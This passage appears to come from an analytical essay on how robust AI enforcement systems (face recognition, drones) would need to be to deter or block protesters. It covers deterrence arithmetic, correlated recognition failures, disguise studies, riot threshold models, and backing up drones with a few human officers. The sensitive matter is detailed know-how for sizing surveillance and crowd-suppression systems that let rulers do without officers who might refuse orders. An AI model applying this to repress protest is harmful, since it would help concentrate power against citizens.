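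Georgia's authorities seem well aware of this dependence. In July 2025 the opposition politician Levan Khabeishvili said on television that a future government would give a $200,000 bonus to police who refused unlawful orders to use force against protesters. Police arrested him that September, and in May 2026 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for sabotage and inciting the government's overthrow. By then the ministry had Polyface licences for an unlimited number of operators.

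## Working out how much robustness is enough

An assessor can calculate a pass mark for an AI enforcer by starting from what the authorities want the system to do. The pass mark is the lowest performance against a resisting population at which the enforcer achieves its aim. The confrontations in Georgia, Hungary, Iran and Hong Kong can't supply one, because humans did so much of the enforcement in each. The inputs below are invented for illustration unless a source is given.

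### Making the march not worth it

A fine deters someone from marching if they expect to lose more than they gain:

*P* × *q* × *F* > *b*

where *P* is the chance that the system identifies them, *q* the chance of a penalty once it has, *F* the size of the penalty and *b* what marching is worth to them.

Suppose a march is worth £100 to someone and the fine is £500. The London riots of August 2011 offer a rough guide to *q*. Police arrested nearly 5,000 people and charged 3,140, and courts convicted 82% of those charged, according to Security Buyer's *Conference report*. About half of those arrested were therefore convicted. With *q* at 0.5, *P* has to exceed 100 / (0.5 × 500), or 40%, so a system that misses more than half the marchers could still be robust enough. If fines follow automatically and *q* is close to 1, *P* has to exceed only about 20%.

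The same fine can't deter an organiser who values the march at £400, because *P* would have to exceed 160%, which no software can achieve. A fine of £2,000 would bring the required *P* back to 40%, so in theory the authorities can always make up for poor recognition with a harsher penalty.

Research on ordinary crime suggests that raising penalties is a weaker substitute for catching people than the formula implies. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. A 4% risk of a £5,000 fine may therefore deter fewer people than a 40% risk of a £500 fine, although the expected cost is the same. Protesters may respond differently, however, and very large fines did seem to frighten people in Georgia.

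The formula also treats people as if they decided once and alone. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled a population that decides repeatedly while the authority adjusts its policy. Each person has a desired level of dissent δ, from 0 to 1, and a boldness β. The authority's level of surveillance is ν, and it is more likely to notice louder dissent. If it tolerates nothing and gives every offender the same penalty ψ, a person speaks out fully when

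βδ > [ν + (1 − ν)δ] × ψ

This is the deterrence condition in reverse. The left side is *b*, the bracket is *P*, ψ is *F*, and *q* is 1. If the penalty instead grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect, the model predicts small acts of defiance, because minor offences are harder to notice and carry smaller penalties.

Daymude and colleagues prove that an authority can silence any population if it tolerates no dissent, observes everything and threatens a penalty that outweighs even the boldest person's gain from dissenting. The proof assumes that everyone believes the threat and that nobody coordinates. A real authority would probably have to tighten its policy gradually, so they simulated one that changed a single setting at a time and kept the changes that left it better off. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority at first allowed all dissent, because punishing nearly everybody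 would have been too great a burden. It then reduced its tolerance step by step, and the most outspoken people toned down their dissent a little each time to stay within the limit. Whether an authority managed to tighten its policy this far depended heavily on how much punishment people would withstand early on. Whether a given *P* passes could therefore depend on the population.

Enforcement can also raise *b* by making people angry. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) cites a study by Koopmans of the German extreme right in the early 1990s. Police intervention tended to escalate those protests, particularly when it was inconsistent, whereas bans and trials reduced participation. An enforcer that misses most marchers and hits a few hard might well look inconsistent to the crowd.

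### Ten cameras, one disguise

*P* covers the whole campaign, during which cameras will usually see a marcher many times. Suppose a disguise defeats 80% of sightings and its wearer passes ten cameras. If the sightings are independent, the chance that at least one camera identifies the wearer is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the disguise instead always works for 80% of wearers and never works for the rest, the chance stays at 20%. The first system is well above the 40% mark and the second is below it, but a test with one sighting per volunteer would give both the same score.

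| Identified at one sighting | Ten independent sightings | Ten sightings that all go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 20% | 89% | 20% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% |

Over ten sightings of each person, software that identifies 10% of faces per sighting and fails at random will identify more people than software that identifies 40% but always fails on the same people. The correlation between failures therefore matters more than the single-sighting rate, and making the cameras fail on different people each time may help more than doubling that rate.

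Real systems fall somewhere between the two columns, probably closer to the right-hand one than an optimistic supplier would assume. Suppose a disguise always works for three-quarters of its wearers, while the software identifies the rest at 80% of sightings. The chance of identifying a wearer is still 20% at one sighting, but it rises to only 25% over ten. The British police trial suggests that real systems behave somewhat like this, because the software seemed to miss some walkers repeatedly. An assessor should therefore send each volunteer past many cameras and count those the system never identifies.

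An operator can make failures less correlated by varying the angle, the lighting, the sensor or the software. A second model that also identifies 20% of wearers, and fails independently of the first, would raise the chance of identifying a wearer from 20% to 36%, even if each model always gave the same answer about the same person. Buying one system for the whole country saves money, but a disguise that works in one city will then probably work in all of them.

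The operator can also link sightings without knowing whose they are. According to the BBC's *The police 'super-recognisers' putting names to faces*, London police used a technique called "face net" to find the same person committing several offences. They wanted to show a judge ten or more offences instead of one, because that sends people to prison. If cameras can follow the same coat through ten marches, a disguise that slips once exposes its wearer to punishment for all ten, so linking raises *F* as well as *P*.

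### Five hundred through the line

Clearing the avenue requires much more robustness. Suppose 10,000 people advance on parliament, and the protest succeeds if 500 get in. The enforcer has to stop more than 95% of the crowd.

Suppose a tenth of the crowd of 10,000 evades, and the enforcer stops 30% of the evaders and 99% of everyone else. Then 700 of the 1,000 evaders get through, along with 90 of the other 9,000. With 790 people through, the enforcer has failed, although it stopped 92% of the crowd. If it had stopped all of the other 9,000, 700 evaders would still have got through.

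The required performance against evaders depends on how many there are. If the system stops 99% of everyone else, the figures are:

| Share of the crowd that evades | Share of evaders the system must stop |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 59% |
| One third | 87% |
| Everyone | 95% |

A system that stops 30% of evaders can hold the avenue as long as they make up less than about 6% of the crowd. It may succeed at one march and fail at the next because more people copied the disguises, even if the disguises and the software stayed the same.

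Correlation between failures matters here too. Suppose engineers raise the stop rate against the 1,000 evaders to 70%. On average 390 people now get through, which is below 500. If failures are independent, the total will rarely differ from that average by more than 50. But suppose all the evaders wear copies of one shirt, which has a 30% chance of working on a given day, depending on the software and the light. Then 1,090 people get through on three days in ten and 90 on the others. The average is still 390, so an assessor who reports only the average would pass the enforcer even though it loses the avenue 30% of the time.

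A second line of drones could make the original system robust enough, but only if it failed on different people. If the two lines failed independently and each stopped 30% of evaders, about 491 people would get through, just under the limit. If both lines missed the same people, at least 700 would get through. All of this assumes that the drones can physically hold 9,500 people, which depends on their capacity, as with alerts.

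### The six best-hidden organisers

If the aim is to find the thirty organisers, the crowd hardly affects the result. To have a 90% chance of finding all of them, the system must have a 99.65% chance of identifying each one. If one organiser has a disguise that cuts that chance to 20%, the chance of finding all thirty can't exceed 20%, however well the system identifies the other 29.

The authorities may not need to catch all thirty organisers. Suppose any five who remain free can keep the campaign going. Six of the thirty have good disguises, and the system has a 20% chance of identifying each of them, compared with 99% for each of the rest. It identifies 83% of organisers on average, but there is a 71% chance that at least five stay free. Identifying every one of the other 24 would lower that chance only to 66%. Raising the identification rate for the six from 20% to 60%, with the rest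 still at 99%, would lower it to 8%.

Test effort should therefore go to the people who are hardest to find. But the search may last for weeks, and ten independent sightings would raise that 20% to 89%. Six organisers could lead a campaign for months if their disguises always worked, but would soon be in custody if they had only been lucky.

### When everyone can see it fail

These calculations fix the number of people who resist, but that number depends partly on how the enforcement seems to be going. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the share of the group they would have to see join a riot before joining it themselves. Joining becomes safer as the crowd grows. If *r*(*t*) is the share who have joined by time *t*, and *G*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, then

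*r*(*t* + 1) = *G*(*r*(*t*))

and the riot stops growing when the two sides are equal.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, and nobody could have told them apart beforehand from their average attitudes.

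Visible evasion could set off a riot in the second crowd. Suppose everyone sees a drone fly past a masked marcher, and each person becomes slightly braver, so that all thresholds fall by one. The two people who had been waiting for two rioters now need only one. They join and the rest follow, so seeing one person evade the drone has brought out 99 more.

The same arithmetic can favour the enforcer. In Granovetter's first crowd, a system would prevent the whole riot if it stopped only the instigator, one person in a hundred, before the window broke. A system that stopped 95 people might do worse if it let the wrong five through in front of everyone else.

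Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, added that people hide their opposition while it seems weak, so a hated government can look secure until a slight surge in opposition reveals how many others feel the same. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) made the same argument about Eastern Europe, where silence had given unpopular governments "an aura of invincibility". An AI enforcer could acquire the same aura, because if people believe that the cameras catch everybody, few will test them, and the system's record will look excellent only because hardly anyone has resisted it. A year with little resistance is therefore poor evidence that the system is robust enough.

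Only failures that other people notice have this effect. People usually don't notice when a fine isn't issued, but a crowd walking past grounded drones would be obvious to everyone, as the open defiance in Budapest was.

Later models help to locate the tipping point, though it remains hard to measure. In *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), which draws on the Tunisian uprising, rebellion spreads once each active person activates at least one other on average. In a simple version of that idea, the enforcer has to stop one in three marchers before they recruit anyone if each would recruit 1.5 others, and two in three if each would recruit three. In the model in *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action* (2026), the largest movements form just below the threshold at which coordination collapses, so an authority that raises people's thresholds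 without passing that point may produce the large movement it was trying to prevent.

In describing its simulations of Kuran's theory, *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) notes that cascades are possible but rare. Nobody can survey a population's thresholds, least of all under a dictator. The models are therefore more useful for showing that a pass mark needs a safety margin than for working out its size. If 500 people inside parliament would be enough to win, a system that lets in 490 has technically passed, but those 490 might bring out thousands more.

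### How well people see through a disguise

Disguises also fool human enforcers. Noyes and Jenkins (2019), in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, asked 26 volunteers to make themselves look unlike their own work photographs, with a £50 prize for the best disguise. The volunteers could change their hair, beards and makeup but not wear hats, scarves or masks. Viewers saw pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person.

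Among 30 students who did not know the faces, the disguises cut accuracy by 35 percentage points. Among another 30 students, whom the researchers had warned about the disguises, accuracy fell by 28 points, which was not significantly better. Among friends and colleagues of the volunteers, it fell by only 11 points, and they recognised 87% of the disguised faces. Noyes and Jenkins suggest that people who know a face have learned how much it normally varies. Strangers rely more on features that are easy to change, such as hair.

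In *Seeing through disguise*, Noyes, Parde and colleagues (2021) gave the same photographs to a face recognition network. It made no mistakes on undisguised faces but recognised only about half of the disguised ones. Averaging the feature vectors of 20 ordinary photographs of each person raised the share of disguised faces it recognised to 65%, but the network also began to confuse people who looked alike. Training it to tell each person apart from the others worked better.

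| Who compared the photographs | Disguised faces recognised |
|---|---|
| People who knew the faces | 87% |
| Network trained on 20 photographs of each person | 72% |
| Strangers warned about disguises | About 67% |
| Network with one photograph | About 50% |

The network dates from 2016, and newer software would probably do better. The researchers also set its threshold to wrongly match only one pair of strangers in 1,000, a stricter standard than the students applied. Still, without extra photographs, the network had the same weakness as human strangers, so adding a human check would not necessarily catch what the software missed.

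People do even worse when a disguise covers the face. In *Masked and elusive*, Sagana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 229 people videos of staged crimes, made to look like poor security footage, and asked whether a photograph showed the culprit. Participants were right 74% of the time when both the video and the photograph showed the full face. When the culprit wore a hat and scarf that left only the eyes visible, they were right 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

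The police investigation of the 2011 London riots contrasts with these results. Davis (2021), in *CCTV and the super-recognisers*, reports that people identified about 4,000 rioters, many of them disguised, from more than 200,000 hours of mostly poor night-time footage, while face recognition software identified one. Some of the most successful officers were super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces. Twenty officers whom Davis's team had tested that April named 600 rioters, about 15% of the total, and one of these officers named 190.

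Talent was only part of the explanation. The officer who named 190 rioters had worked with London gangs and made about 90% of the identifications from street knowledge and memory, according to a newspaper profile archived by News Sniffer. Many of those rioters had covered their faces, and the officer recognised them by their eyes. The investigation resembles the experiment with friends and colleagues more than the one with strangers. Nobody knows how many rioters the police failed to name, so the identification rate can't be calculated.

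Software from 2011 is a poor guide to what is possible now. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* describes today's networks as at least equal to the best human performers. That claim concerns face recognition in general, and disguises are a harder test. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, studied 270 Berlin police officers, 68 of whom met laboratory criteria for super-recognisers. As a group, those 68 did better than their colleagues on real police material, but Ramon and Vowels consider it an open question how super-recognisers compare with software.

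### Perfection, parity or less

None of the aims above strictly requires a perfect score, though there is an argument for demanding one. A determined opponent looks for the worst case, and if many enforcers share a design, one failure can become thousands. Go programs that beat every human still lost almost every game to an opponent that had found the right trick. But evasion takes effort, and many people won't bother. Even if everyone evades, the line in front of parliament can let 499 people through. Finding all thirty organisers comes closest to requiring perfection, and human police have seldom managed it.

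Human parity is a more natural standard, since the argument about AI and power concerns machines that replace people. If a ruler could hold the country with police who miss half of all disguised faces, a machine that misses half might seem good enough. Even a lower standard might do, because software can watch every camera at once and so gets many more chances than an officer does. It also doesn't refuse orders unless someone has built it to. Suppose soldiers would hold the avenue 95% of the time if they obeyed, but obey only half the time, about as often as armies attacked protesters in the historical cases. They would hold it about 48% of the time, so a machine that always obeyed would need to succeed only about 48% of the time to match them.

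The case for requiring AI enforcers to be more robust than human officers, rather than equally robust, is that copies of one program can all make the same mistake. Human officers each see a crowd slightly differently, and one who notices a cardboard box crossing a square will probably go and lift it, while a thousand copies of one program may all ignore it. A program that matches officers on a single photograph can therefore do much worse than they would over a whole march. If that happens, a ruler who has dismissed the police has nobody to send instead.

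The second argument seems stronger for interdiction, where one shared failure can lose the avenue in an afternoon. For fines, a system much less accurate than a person on each sighting may be enough, as long as it doesn't always fail in the same way. In both cases, the assessor should compare what the human and AI forces achieve as a whole, including refusals and blind spots, rather than how well a person and a program match two pictures.

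### Keeping a few officers

A ruler can back up the drones with a small number of human officers. In the earlier example, 790 people got through and the limit was just under 500. If each officer can stop three people, 97 officers behind the drones would reduce that number to 499. The system would then stay within the limit while stopping only 30% of evaders. Without the officers, it would have to stop 59%. With no machines at all, the same task would take about 3,170 officers, so even a system that fails badly against evaders could reduce the number of people whose cooperation the ruler needs by 97%.

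Knowing the organisers' faces would also help a small unit of officers to find them. If the software identifies a disguised organiser 20% of the time, and an officer who knows that organiser does so 87% of the time, together they would identify the organiser about 90% of the time, assuming that they fail independently. But officers can identify people only in the footage they see, and twenty people watching eight hours a day would have needed 1,250 days to watch the London footage. If software selected the clips, the officers would never see the marchers it had failed to detect.

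The reserve brings back the possibility of refusal, on a smaller scale. If a third of the 97 officers refused to leave their vans, about 595 people would reach parliament. A ruler could guard against that by keeping 150 officers, so that a third could refuse without changing the result. It is far easier to choose, pay and watch 150 people than 3,170, though each of the 150 would know how much depended on them.
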